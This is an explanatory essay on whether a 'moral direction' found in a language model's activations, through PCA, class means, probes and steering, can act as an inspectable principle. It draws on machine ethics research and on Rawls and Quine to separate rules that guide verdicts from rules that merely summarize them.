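# Can a moral direction found inside a language model serve as an inspectable principle of its judgments?

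## What is the objection that a machine's learned morality is opaque?

Machine ethics is the field, part computer science and part philosophy, that asks how to make computer systems behave in morally acceptable ways. For example, a care robot has to decide how hard to press a patient who refuses her pills, and a chatbot has to answer a man who asks whether he may read his partner's messages. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, describes the field as a search for constraints on behaviour that are formal, unambiguous and possible to implement. That description suits machines whose rules somebody has written down, but many of the systems that people now consult on moral questions have no such rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learned most of whatever morality they have from enormous quantities of text. Critics raise the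 opacity objection, which is that nobody can show the principle behind such a model's verdicts (its outputs that an act is right, wrong, acceptable or unacceptable).

### Writing rules in and learning from cases

The usual division of the field into top-down and bottom-up approaches goes back to *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). A top-down designer picks an ethical theory and programs it. The easiest to program is act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best total consequences. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) gives an algorithm for it. For each person an act affects, the algorithm multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2) by its duration and its probability. It then adds up the products and chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose that cancelling a lunch gives one person a displeasure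 of −1 for two days with probability 0.5, and gives another a pleasure of 2 for one day with certainty. The total is −1 + 2 = 1, so the algorithm chooses keeping the lunch only if its total is higher than 1. Even someone who thinks this a poor account of what friends owe each other can see the principle and identify which number or assumption to dispute.

Top-down machines also have problems, and Song and Yeung (2022) name two in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*. Philosophers do not agree on a moral theory, so any choice of one is contestable, and morality may be impossible to codify. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a strong version of the second objection, particularism, which holds that moral thought does not depend on principles at all. On a weaker version, correct principles exist, but it may be impossible to turn them into a workable procedure. For example, a strict utilitarian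 machine would need the probability of every outcome and a common scale for everyone's welfare.

A bottom-up designer collects cases together with people's judgements about them, and lets a learning algorithm adjust the system until it reproduces those judgements. The developers choose the architecture, the algorithm and the training material, but the algorithm sets the parameters that determine the system's answers, without anyone writing a moral rule. In an early experiment, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and allowing to die that differed in motive and consequence. The network then gave plausible answers to new cases. Anderson and Anderson, who report the experiment, consider it a weakness of such networks that they cannot give reasoned arguments for their answers.

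But learning from examples does not by itself lead to opacity, as the Andersons' own system shows. It dealt with one medical dilemma: a competent patient refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons scored each option from −2 to 2 on how far it satisfied or violated each of three duties (to respect autonomy, to avoid harm, to do good), which gave 18 possible cases. The program was trained on four of them, along with the same four in reverse as examples of the wrong choice. It started from the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other and narrowed that until it fitted the examples. The resulting rule gave the answer that ethicists agree on in the other 14 cases, and it can be stated in one sentence: a health worker should challenge the patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and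 accepting it would either do any harm or forgo a great deal of good.

So a machine can learn a principle from cases and present it in a form people can inspect. This program could do so because ethicists had fixed its vocabulary beforehand. It had three duties and could only combine them into logical conditions. A neural network that learns from raw text gets no such vocabulary, and whatever it uses in place of the three duties is spread over millions or billions of numbers.

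### Two complaints in one

The opacity objection usually conflates the complaint that nobody can see how the learned system reaches its verdicts with the complaint that there may be no principle behind them.

A machine could contain only a list of forty thousand acts, each labeled "right" or "wrong" according to a survey. Anyone could open the file and find that a certain lie is labeled wrong, but nothing in it would explain why that lie differs from the white lie two lines down. The machine would be fully visible and have no principle. If the owner of the utilitarian calculator encrypted its program and kept the key, the calculator would still follow a single principle without exception, but outsiders couldn't see it. Disclosure would fix the calculator's problem but not the list's, since the list is already open to everyone.

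Anyone who holds a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can print every one of them, and several companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The first complaint, that people cannot see how the network reaches its moral judgments, therefore cannot be about secrecy alone. People lack a description, in terms they understand, of what the arithmetic amounts to. Such a description would answer the first complaint, but it could strengthen the second, that the judgments rest on no sound principle. It might show that the network condemns acts that its training text tends to mention alongside angry words, or that it holds thousands of local associations with no common principle.

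A defender of learned systems can resist the second complaint by appealing to particularism. If Dancy is right, good human judges have no complete set of principles either, so it is unfair to fault a machine for lacking one. Song and Yeung use particularism against top-down machines, but it helps bottom-up ones for the same reason. However, a particularist still expects a judge to point to whatever made this act wrong, for example that it broke a promise someone relied on, and nobody could get even that much out of the list. The second complaint therefore survives as a more modest demand for the reason in the case at hand.

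### What the critics ask for

People who object that a machine's learned morality is opaque want different things from it. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the ethical reasoning systems that researchers had built, and they count "scrutability" among the practical requirements. People put up with a satellite navigation system that picks a strange route without explanation, but they are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy, because a moral value is by definition something they consider critically important. Scrutability, on this account, may mean that people can read the system's rules in its design documents, which requires that it has such rules, or that they can extract an explanation after the event.

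Anderson and Anderson argue that a machine that makes correct ethical judgements but has no principles to appeal to lacks something essential to being accepted as an ethical agent. They compare this to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting merely in accordance with it. They also make the practical argument that a machine with a principle has a way to work out what to do in situations its makers did not foresee.

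Both papers build on the philosopher James Moor's classification of ethical agents. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) distinguishes four kinds. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is an ethical impact agent because it has ethical effects. A cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out is an implicit ethical agent because its designers built ethical considerations into it. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, free will and thoughts that are about things. Moor wants robot ethics to aim at explicit ethical agents, and he allows that such an agent might acquire its ethics through neural network training.

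Moor's requirements for an explicit agent are less settled than later citations suggest. Dennis and Fisher take his original 2006 classification to require that explicit agents be able to justify their choices. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a short summary on a robotics site, attributes that ability to full agents instead. In the 2007 text, Moor treats justification chiefly as a test. Because people disagree about ethics, he thinks that assessing the justifications a robot gives when asked is more convincing than comparing its decisions with human ones. He also writes there that an explicit agent will have general principles, "or at least act as if it had" them. This qualification is important, but it is missing from his later version of the article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). If acting as if one had a principle is enough, then any rule that fits the machine's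 past verdicts will do, even one that played no part in producing them (a summary of verdicts). If the machine must really have the principle, its verdicts have to depend on it, which makes it a guiding principle.

Moor's test has also become easier to pass than he could have expected. A current chatbot will write a fluent justification for almost any verdict, and often for the opposite verdict too. Some of these justifications are better than most people could write. A persuasive justification is some evidence of competence, as Moor thought, but it doesn't show whether the considerations it cites played any part in reaching the verdict.

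Song and Yeung give the fullest account of why opacity does harm in the moral case. They trace the harm to developers' lack of influence, since developers set the conditions under which a solution may emerge but do not control the solution itself. When AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol, it made some moves that professional commentators could not interpret, and its developers could not tell whether such a move was an error to fix or brilliant play. In Go, a surprising move is often an advantage, and the final score shows who played better, but a moral verdict has no comparable test. When a learned system does something that looks immoral, people do not know whether it malfunctioned or faithfully applied a novel principle that it mislearned from the data, so they cannot reasonably predict what it will do next. Song and Yeung list two further faults of bottom-up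 systems, both of which opacity makes worse. Training data from ordinary people carries their prejudices, and a feature that never came up in training may decide a future case. If the system's rule could be stated, an inspector could look for the prejudice or notice the missing feature.

Song and Yeung propose a hybrid. Explicit algorithms contain several moral rules, and each rule applies when the information it needs is available or easy to compute. Machine learning only estimates the rules' inputs. Anyone can then trace which rule applied and with what values, but not how the network arrived at those values. They accept this remaining opacity as a worthwhile tradeoff. The hybrid is a real improvement, but the opaque part is sometimes the part in dispute. Two people may agree that cruelty is wrong but disagree about whether a certain remark was cruel, and the hybrid would leave that question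 to a network without showing how it reached the answer.

### Looking for the concept inside the network

The hybrid keeps the moral principle outside the network. A different proposal lets the network make the judgment and has researchers look inside it. If the network has learned something like a concept of right and wrong, that concept should be detectable in its computations, and a researcher who finds it can show a critic how any given act is represented there. Researchers first tried this with BERT, an early language model from Google. Even complete success might meet only part of the demand, because a model could have the concept without using it to reach its answers. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, treats having moral concepts and being responsive to moral reasons as separate capacities, both necessary for moral agency.

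A language model turns a text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below, and the model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible next word. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. (Strictly, the model computes one list for each word or fragment of a word, and researchers use the final list or average them all.) The list has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry may not mean anything to a human reader.

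Now shrink the model until an activation, h, has just two entries, and feed it four short texts. The figures are invented.

| Text | Activation h | Score |
|---|---|---|
| returning a lost wallet | (4, −1) | 1.6 |
| keeping a promise | (−2, 3) | 1.2 |
| stealing a wallet | (2, −3) | −1.2 |
| breaking a promise | (−4, 1) | −1.6 |

Separating the right acts from the wrong ones takes both entries. The first entry alone ranks stealing a wallet (2) above keeping a promise (−2), and the second alone ranks breaking a promise (1) above returning a wallet (−1). A direction is an arrow of length 1 in the space of activations, such as v = (0.6, 0.8). The score of a text is the dot product of v and h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the returned wallet, that gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.6. The score measures how far the activation extends along the arrow. Both acts that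 people call right score above zero and both that they call wrong score below it, so v is a moral direction for this toy model.

Four texts are weak evidence. The arrow (0.71, 0.71) sorts them equally well, and so do many others. The problem is worse for larger activations. If an activation has thousands of entries and there are only a hundred texts, some direction will sort the texts to match almost any set of labels, including random ones. A direction becomes interesting when it also sorts texts that weren't used to choose it.

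The score is only a reading. To find out whether the model's output responds to the direction, researchers intervene while the model runs, which they call steering. They replace the activation h with

h′ = h + a·v

where a is a number that sets the strength of the push. Take the stolen wallet, h = (2, −3), and let a = 3. Then a·v = (1.8, 2.4) and h′ = (3.8, −0.6). The new score is 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 1.8, which is the old score plus 3. Because v has length 1, steering always raises the score by exactly a, and it leaves untouched whatever the activation encodes at right angles to v. The later layers then carry on from h′ as if nothing had happened. If the model used to call stealing a wallet wrong and now calls it acceptable, its verdict responds to a push along v. If the verdict stays put however hard the push, the later layers probably make little use of that direction for this purpose.

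The result can depend on which version of a model the researcher studies. A base model has learned only to predict text. If asked whether stealing is wrong, it may continue with another question, because its training text includes many questionnaires. Developers usually then turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it to answer as an assistant, using sample replies and ratings of its own replies. Only the tuned model gives verdicts in the ordinary sense. The experimenter has to construct one for a base model, for instance by entering "Stealing a wallet is" and comparing the probabilities of "wrong" and "fine" as the next word. The further training changes the weights, so a direction found in the base model may still sort acts correctly in the tuned model but have more or less influence on its answers. Comparing the two models also gives a clue to where a direction came from. A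 direction already present in the base model reflects how people write about wrongdoing, and one that appears only after tuning owes something to what the developers chose to reward.

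## How is a moral direction found, and what did the first one show?

The search for a moral direction began at the Technical University of Darmstadt with a device that did not use one. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, fed questions such as "Should I kill people?" to a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a single vector (its embedding). They encoded the answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not" in the same way and computed

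bias = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A positive bias means the question's embedding is closer to that of the "yes" answer than to that of the "no" answer. The group averaged the bias over ten forms of question, including "Is it allowed to …?", "Is it recommended to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". Averaging reduces the effect of wording, but it also combines permission, prudence and manners into one number.

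This device could rate only questions that came with a pair of answers. In an early preprint, *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) switched to an encoder built on BERT and tried a more general method from research on gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had subtracted the vectors of paired male and female words and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation in the differences. Schramowski's group looked for a similar direction for right and wrong.

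### The MoralDirection study

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) developed the method in full in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022. They took 64 verbs, some warm ("smile", "welcome", "comfort"), some grim ("murder", "slander", "pollute") and some in between ("eat", "travel", "talk"). They put each verb into the ten questions, encoded the questions and averaged the ten embeddings to get one vector per verb.

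They then ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the 64 vectors. PCA treats the vectors as points and finds the direction along which they spread out most, called the first principal component. They took this component as the moral direction m, named it the MoralDirection, and scored any phrase by the dot product of m with the phrase's embedding.

The first component explained 25.64% of the variance in the vectors. The paper wrongly calls this "the majority", though the authors concede that it might look low. Their better argument is that the first component correlated strongly with people's moral answers, whereas the next two had practically no correlation with them (0.03 and −0.01).

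Those answers came from 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries. Both groups answered 117 yes-or-no questions, some about bare verbs ("Should I kill?") and most about verbs with a context ("Should I kill time?"). The model's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. Squaring those figures shows that the scores account for roughly three fifths of the variation in people's answers, which is a lot for a direction computed from 64 verbs without any context.

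The authors also tested the direction on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios by Hendrycks and colleagues. They extracted 966 pairs of statements in which a small change makes a moral difference, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. The statement that scored higher on the direction was the better one, according to the benchmark, in 84.16% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The method used none of the benchmark's training examples.

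Finally, they used the direction to restrain another model. As GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, chose each next word, a filter scored the sentence with each candidate added and dropped the candidates that took the score below a threshold. On prompts that already leaned towards toxic language, a threshold of zero cut the probability of at least one toxic continuation in several attempts from 0.71 to 0.31. In *Tactful machines*, TU Darmstadt's notice about the work, Schramowski points out that the filter needs no access to the other model's parameters. The filter's rule is simple to state, since it drops a word if the score falls below zero. But as in the hybrid that Song and Yeung propose, a network handles the contested part, here the scoring, and nobody can state a similar rule for what makes the score fall.

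### What the choice of verbs built in

PCA was given no labels marking which of the 64 verbs were good, but a check by the researchers suggests that the moral direction it found in BERT depended on the choice of verbs. They repeated the procedure three times, each time with 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs. The first component explained only 14.73% of the variance on average. Its correlation with people's answers was moderate for two of the draws (0.64 and 0.60) and absent for the third (−0.01), even though the third included "kill", "suffer" and "defend".

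The first component is the direction along which the input vectors differ most. If many of the verbs are like "hug" and "comfort" and many of the others are like "murder" and "torture", that direction will probably separate the two groups. If the list also includes verbs like "knit", "estimate" and "telephone", the direction may reflect some other difference. The choice of verbs therefore largely took the place of the labels used in other methods.

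The group took most of the warm and grim verbs from the lists of "Do's" and "Don'ts" behind the Moral Choice Machine. Schramowski and colleagues had made those lists by ranking about 20,000 verbs by how close their vectors lay to a set of pleasant words, including "rainbow", "vacation" and "diploma", and how far from a set of unpleasant ones, including "cancer", "poverty" and "accident". The top 50 verbs became the Do's, including "brunch", "picnic" and "sightsee". The bottom 50 became the Don'ts, including "rot", "suppurate" and "exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame. The group checked the split against AFINN, a dictionary that rates words by sentiment, and took the agreement as confirmation. The agreement shows that the lists separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Some unpleasant things, such as murder, are also wrong, but others, such as rotting, are not.

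The direction was not merely an artefact of the list, because a fresh set of Do's and Don'ts with no verb in common with the original gave a first component that correlated with the old one at 0.92. Choosing verbs also cannot create a distinction that a model does not encode. The Universal Sentence Encoder, an older network, gave no single clear direction (its first two components explained 12.11% and 7.86% of the variance). So BERT did encode the difference between these kinds of verb, and the researchers chose that difference out of the many that BERT encodes. The Andersons' medical program also depended on a vocabulary that people fixed in advance, but that vocabulary consisted of three duties, which a critic can dispute one at a time.

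### What reason does a score give?

The study's table lists the model's scores beside people's answers, both on a scale from −1 to 1. For people, 1 means everyone answered yes, −1 means everyone answered no, and 0 means an even split. The authors rescaled the model's scores by dividing them by the most extreme one, for "killing people".

| Phrase | Model's score | Students | Online participants |
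|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

"Killing time" is the most impressive row. The procedure used only the bare verb "kill", yet adding the harmless noun "time" moved the score from −0.9 to 0.4, close to what people answered. BERT's embedding evidently reflects the idiom. Anyone asked why killing time is fine would say that nobody dies, but the score is only a sum of products that comes out positive and doesn't include that reason.

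The score for "helping a thief" also has the same sign as people's answers, but it may not reflect the reason a person might give, that helping a thief makes you party to the theft. The model scored "helping old people" at 0.1, well below plain "helping", though nearly everyone approved of it. No moral consideration explains why it should be worse to help the old than to help in general. One possible explanation is that writing about old age often mentions illness and decline, and these associations pulled the embedding towards the unpleasant end. "Thief", as an unpleasant noun, may have lowered its phrase's score in the same way, producing the right sign without anything in the model that corresponds to complicity. Two scores on one scale are not enough to tell whether this happened.

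"Eating meat" is harder to classify as a hit or a miss. Its score of −0.6 equals the score for stealing and is only 0.1 above the score for eating humans. The students split evenly on the question, while about nine in ten online participants said yes. The killing of animals may have lowered the score, since "slaughter" was among the 64 verbs and texts about meat mention slaughter. But health warnings could have lowered it as well. When the researchers had BERT fill the gap in a sentence of the form "Eating meat is a … behaviour", the most likely words included "dangerous", "healthy" and "prohibited". A vegetarian could not tell from the score whether it reflected objections to killing animals or concerns about health.

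The same gap-filling test casts doubt on whether the score reflects BERT's own judgment. "Harming strangers" scored −1.0, the same as killing people, yet BERT's top completions for it included "normal" and "natural". The authors acknowledge the mismatch.

The researchers write that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong" and that people should not use them for actual advice. Their study aimed to measure which norms BERT had absorbed from the unknown people who wrote its training text, mostly English books and Wikipedia. They add that BERT sometimes mishandles negation. By their own account, then, a score is more like an opinion poll of those writers than a principle. Wide disapproval is some evidence that a good reason for it exists, but a person who wanted to know why her act was wrong would still have to find that reason herself.

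### Three recipes for a direction

Later researchers have mostly computed directions in one of three ways. Suppose a model has produced an activation hᵢ for each of a set of texts, and let h̄ stand for the average activation. The Darmstadt recipe takes as v the unit vector that maximises the spread of the scores:

Σᵢ (v · (hᵢ − h̄))²

PCA leaves the sign of v open, so the researcher still needs a few labelled texts to decide which end is "right".

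The other two recipes use labels throughout. The difference of class means averages the activations of the right texts and of the wrong texts separately, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1:

v = (h̄_right − h̄_wrong) / |h̄_right − h̄_wrong|

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the text describes something right:

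p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the right texts and close to 0 for the wrong ones. The moral direction is then w scaled to length 1.

The toy model from the previous section shows how much a moral direction can depend on the method used to find it. Its four activations were (4, −1) for returning a lost wallet, (−2, 3) for keeping a promise, (2, −3) for stealing a wallet and (−4, 1) for breaking a promise. The probe's direction below is the one it approaches with long training.

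| Recipe | Direction v | Returning wallet | Keeping promise | Stealing wallet | Breaking promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (0.85, −0.53) | 3.9 | −3.3 | 3.3 | −3.9 |
| Difference of class means | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Probe weights | (0.55, 0.83) | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Here PCA finds a direction that explains 87% of the variance but separates wallets from promises instead of right from wrong, because these four activations differ more by topic than by morality. Both methods that use labels score right above wrong, but they differ in the sizes of the scores. Returning a wallet scores three times as high as keeping a promise with the class means, while the two score equally with the probe. Nothing about wallets or promises shows which method is correct, so the size of a score is less trustworthy than its sign.

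PCA can still find the direction in this case if it is applied to the differences within each pair. Subtracting the activation for stealing the wallet from the one for returning it gives (2, 2). Subtracting in the opposite order for the promise gives (−2, −2). The topic cancels out, and the differences vary most along (0.71, 0.71), the same direction that the class means gave. This works because the texts in each pair differ only in the respect under study.

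### Representation reading

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) popularized PCA on differences in *Representation Engineering*. They named the field after the paper's title and divided it into representation reading and representation control. Reading means finding a concept's direction and using the score to tell what the model represents, and control means changing the activations. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) keeps this division. Zou and colleagues argued that researchers can study a network without tracing it neuron by neuron, just as psychologists can study thinking without deriving it from neurotransmitters.

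Their reading procedure has three steps. The researcher first wraps each example in a template that asks about the concept, which for morality begins "Consider the acceptability of the action in the following scenario". The researcher then records the activation at the last word or word fragment, just before the model would reply. Finally, the researcher groups the examples into pairs (between 5 and 128 usually suffice), subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, scales the differences to a common length and takes their first principal component as the direction. By default the pairs are random, and the method uses labels only to fix the direction's sign and to choose a layer.

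The direction found from unlabelled scenarios in the commonsense morality part of ETHICS classified right and wrong with 85.0% accuracy. BERT's direction had about the same accuracy on pairs from the same benchmark, although the two tests are not strictly comparable. For the benchmark's scenarios about pleasure and pain, accuracy was 81.0%, and it dropped a great deal without the template.

The template improves accuracy but makes the score harder to interpret. If a researcher asks a model whether an action is acceptable and reads the activation just before the reply, the activation may already encode the reply. The score would then express the verdict as a number without giving the reason for it. The Darmstadt templates were also questions ("Should I …?"), but BERT did not go on to answer them.

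Zou and colleagues also found a second kind of direction, meant to track immoral behaviour rather than judgements about it. They recorded activations while a model played a highly moral or a highly immoral person. They demonstrated the resulting indicator on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a chatbot without the usual safety training. It activated when the model's output raised the possibility of threatening children with a firearm, but also on the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. Zou and colleagues suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral acts, so the indicator may not track intent.

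To test control of a model's behaviour, the researchers used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that counts a player's immoral acts. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model had an immorality score of 100.2 over 30 games. When pushed towards moral and power-averse play, it scored 93.5 and earned almost the same reward in the games. When pushed the other way, it scored 110.0. The effect was smaller in the 13-billion-parameter version, which scored 96.6 without intervention, 92.4 when pushed towards moral play and 97.6 when pushed the other way. The researchers made these changes with small extra weight matrices trained on the contrast between instructions to play a moral and an immoral character, so the results are only indirect evidence about the direction that reached 85%.

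The same paper used scenarios about pleasure and pain to compare several methods of finding a direction, and the difference of class means did best overall. The probe detected the concept most accurately, but steering with its direction hardly changed the model's behaviour.

In September 2023, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) reported a similar finding. The researchers used pairs of scenarios from ETHICS in which one is more pleasant than the other, for example a new toothbrush whose bristles feel soft and one whose bristles hurt the gums. They embedded the scenarios with text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial model from OpenAI, and kept only the first principal component. Their best method, which applied PCA to the differences between paired embeddings, picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of test pairs. The best set-up that applied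 PCA to the embeddings of single scenarios reached 68.4%, and a large BERT model trained on the benchmark's full set of labelled examples reached 74.6%.

A wellbeing direction has one advantage over a moral direction as a source of reasons. To a utilitarian, an act is right because of how pleasant its outcome is for the people affected, so a reliable wellbeing score would be an input to the Andersons' utilitarian algorithm, whereas a moral score supplies only the conclusion. But 73.7% is far from reliable, the labels reflect what a typical American would find pleasant, and someone who rejects utilitarianism would want other inputs, such as whether anybody broke a promise.

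### What researchers use now

Some recent work on morality uses the difference of class means. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, apply it to 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Instead of one direction for right and wrong, they compute one for each of the five concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They then test the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, using the same dot product as the Darmstadt study. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, also work from contrasts. They use matched pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three words or word fragments, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. They copy the output of single model components from processing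 one phrase into the processing of the other and measure how much the answer changes. As with the pairing in the toy example, nothing that the two phrases share can account for the change.

The smallest version of the class-means method uses one text on each side. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) subtracts the activation for a single negative prompt from that for a single positive one, for example betrayal from loyalty, and adds multiples of the result while the model answers a moral questionnaire. Any accidental difference between the two prompts ends up in the direction, because there are no other pairs to average it out. Researchers also still use probes. Yu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Karami and colleagues, who found that linear classifiers could identify moral foundations from activations, best in the middle layers. *How Language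 Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) extends the approach from single directions to sets of related ones.

Directions computed from class means still depend on the texts the researcher chooses. Yu and colleagues compute their care direction in two ways, subtracting either the average for texts about the other foundations or the average for breaches of social convention. The two results are different directions, though both are labelled "care". A critic who wants to know what a moral direction encodes therefore has to check which texts went into the subtracted average.

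## What separates a principle that guides verdicts from a summary of them?

Even if a direction computed from well-chosen texts matches people's judgments of nearly every act a researcher tests, it may only summarize the model's answers. Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed, in arguments about moral rules and grammar, and their distinctions apply here with little adjustment.

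### Rules that come after the verdicts

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, contrasts two views of rules. On the summary view, people first decide particular cases without the rule, in Rawls's discussion by asking which act would do the most good. When the same kind of case keeps coming up, somebody formulates a rule that records how such cases were decided. Rawls imagines a person who decides on utilitarian grounds not to tell a dying man what his illness is, and after some similar occasions adopts the rule that one should not tell. The rule has no authority of its own. People adopt it because they estimate that it will give the right decision in a large enough share of cases, and anyone may set it aside when a case looks unusual.

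On the practice view, rules come before cases because they define what people are doing. A person alone in a field can throw a ball or slide into a bag but cannot steal a base, because stealing a base exists only within the game of baseball. If a batter asked for four strikes, arguing that four would be best on this occasion, people would assume he was joking. Everyone in a practice has to know its rules, and Rawls adds that it is not enough to "act as if they were obeying the rules". In 2007, Moor was willing to accept a robot that only acted as if it were obeying them.

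A moral direction matches the summary view quite closely. People label examples first, and the researcher then fits the probe to those labels. The direction's standing is statistical, since the accuracy that Zou and colleagues reported estimates how often a rule gives the answer people had already reached on other grounds. The direction does not define wrongdoing either, because a negative dot product is not what makes stealing wrong.

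However, Rawls's contrast concerns a rule's origin and authority, and its origin doesn't determine its later role. A doctor who adopts the rule about dying patients decides by it from then on, even though it began as a summary. Likewise, a researcher might derive a direction from a model's past verdicts and find that the model had been using it all along.

### Fitting and guiding

Quine's *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) distinguishes rules that guide behavior from rules that only fit it. Quine imagines two grammars of English that have different rules but count exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, in that both describe it truly. Each grammar guides only the boys who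 learned it, because guiding "is a matter of cause and effect". Neither guides native speakers, apart from a few rules left over from their schooling.

For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted an intermediate notion, on which native speakers follow rules they cannot state. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could show that a speaker was following one unstated grammar rather than another that yields the same sentences. More sentences cannot help, since the two grammars agree on all of them. Asking the speaker is circular, because the linguist does not yet know what the question means. The evidence would have to come from the speaker's other dispositions, such as which transformations of a sentence they will accept. King's *Quine and Chomsky* reports, but disputes, a general consensus that Chomsky answered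 this criticism adequately.

A language model resembles Quine's native speaker. It gives verdicts, nobody taught it a rule for them, and any rule it states when asked is another output to explain. But a researcher can intervene inside a model, which no linguist could do inside an English speaker in 1970, and so get evidence beyond the verdicts. Intervention also makes Chomsky's intermediate notion usable, because the researcher can test whether the verdicts depend on a rule. If they do, the rule can count as a guiding principle, whether or not the model can state it.

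People who ask for a reason want more than a cause. Philosophers distinguish explanatory, motivating and justifying reasons. Suppose a teacher fails an essay. A sleepless night may explain why she marked it so harshly. Her motivating reason is the consideration she acted on, that the essay looked copied. If the pupil did copy it, that fact justifies the mark, and would do so even if she had failed him out of spite.

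If a model's verdicts depend on a score, a low score explains a verdict of "wrong" in the way a sleepless night can explain a poor mark, though it may not justify the verdict. Calling the score the model's motivating reason also requires the much more contentious claim that the model takes something to count against the act.

### Two machines with the same verdicts

The toy model from the first section shows how a direction can fit a machine's verdicts without guiding them. Two imaginary machines convert text into pairs of numbers, called activations, in the same way. The scoring machine keeps the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and calls an act acceptable if its score along v is above zero and wrong if it is below. The copying machine has no direction and stores the four acts from the toy model with their verdicts: returning a lost wallet (4, −1) and keeping a promise (−2, 3) as acceptable, stealing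 a wallet (2, −3) and breaking a promise (−4, 1) as wrong. Given a new act, it finds the nearest stored activation and repeats its verdict.

| New act | Activation h | Score | Nearest stored act | Verdict of both machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paying a debt | (3, 1) | 2.6 | returning a lost wallet | acceptable |
| visiting a sick friend | (−1, 3) | 1.8 | keeping a promise | acceptable |
| cheating a customer | (1, −4) | −2.6 | stealing a wallet | wrong |
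| revealing a secret | (−3, 0) | −1.8 | breaking a promise | wrong |

A probe is trained on activations and verdicts, and the two machines produce the same ones for these acts. Training therefore gives the same direction in both machines, and the probe sorts the acts perfectly in each. A researcher who had only the probe could not tell which machine she was studying.

More cases would eventually expose a difference. Keeping a banknote found in the street, at (1, −0.5), scores 0.2, so the scoring machine accepts it. It is closer to stealing a wallet (distance 2.7) than to returning one (3.0), so the copying machine condemns it. But this disagreement shows only that the machines differ, and the researcher has to intervene to find out which one uses the direction.

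Steering, the obvious intervention, is misleading here. The push from the first section, three units along v, moves the stolen wallet to (3.8, −0.6), and the scoring machine now accepts the theft. The copying machine also accepts it, even though it contains no such direction, because the push has moved the activation closest to a different stored act, returning a lost wallet.

Two measurements distinguish the machines. As the push grows, the scoring machine changes its verdict when the score passes zero, whatever the act. The copying machine changes its verdict on stealing a wallet at a score of about 0.23, and on breaking a promise at about −0.17. The second, cleaner measurement changes the activation but keeps the score fixed. Adding (4, −3) to an activation does this, since 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. It moves the banknote from (1, −0.5) to (5, −3.5), where the score is still 0.2, so the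 scoring machine's verdict cannot change. But the nearest act is now returning a lost wallet, so the copying machine switches from "wrong" to "acceptable". Its verdicts therefore depend on something the score leaves out. The direction fits both machines' verdicts but guides only the scoring machine's.

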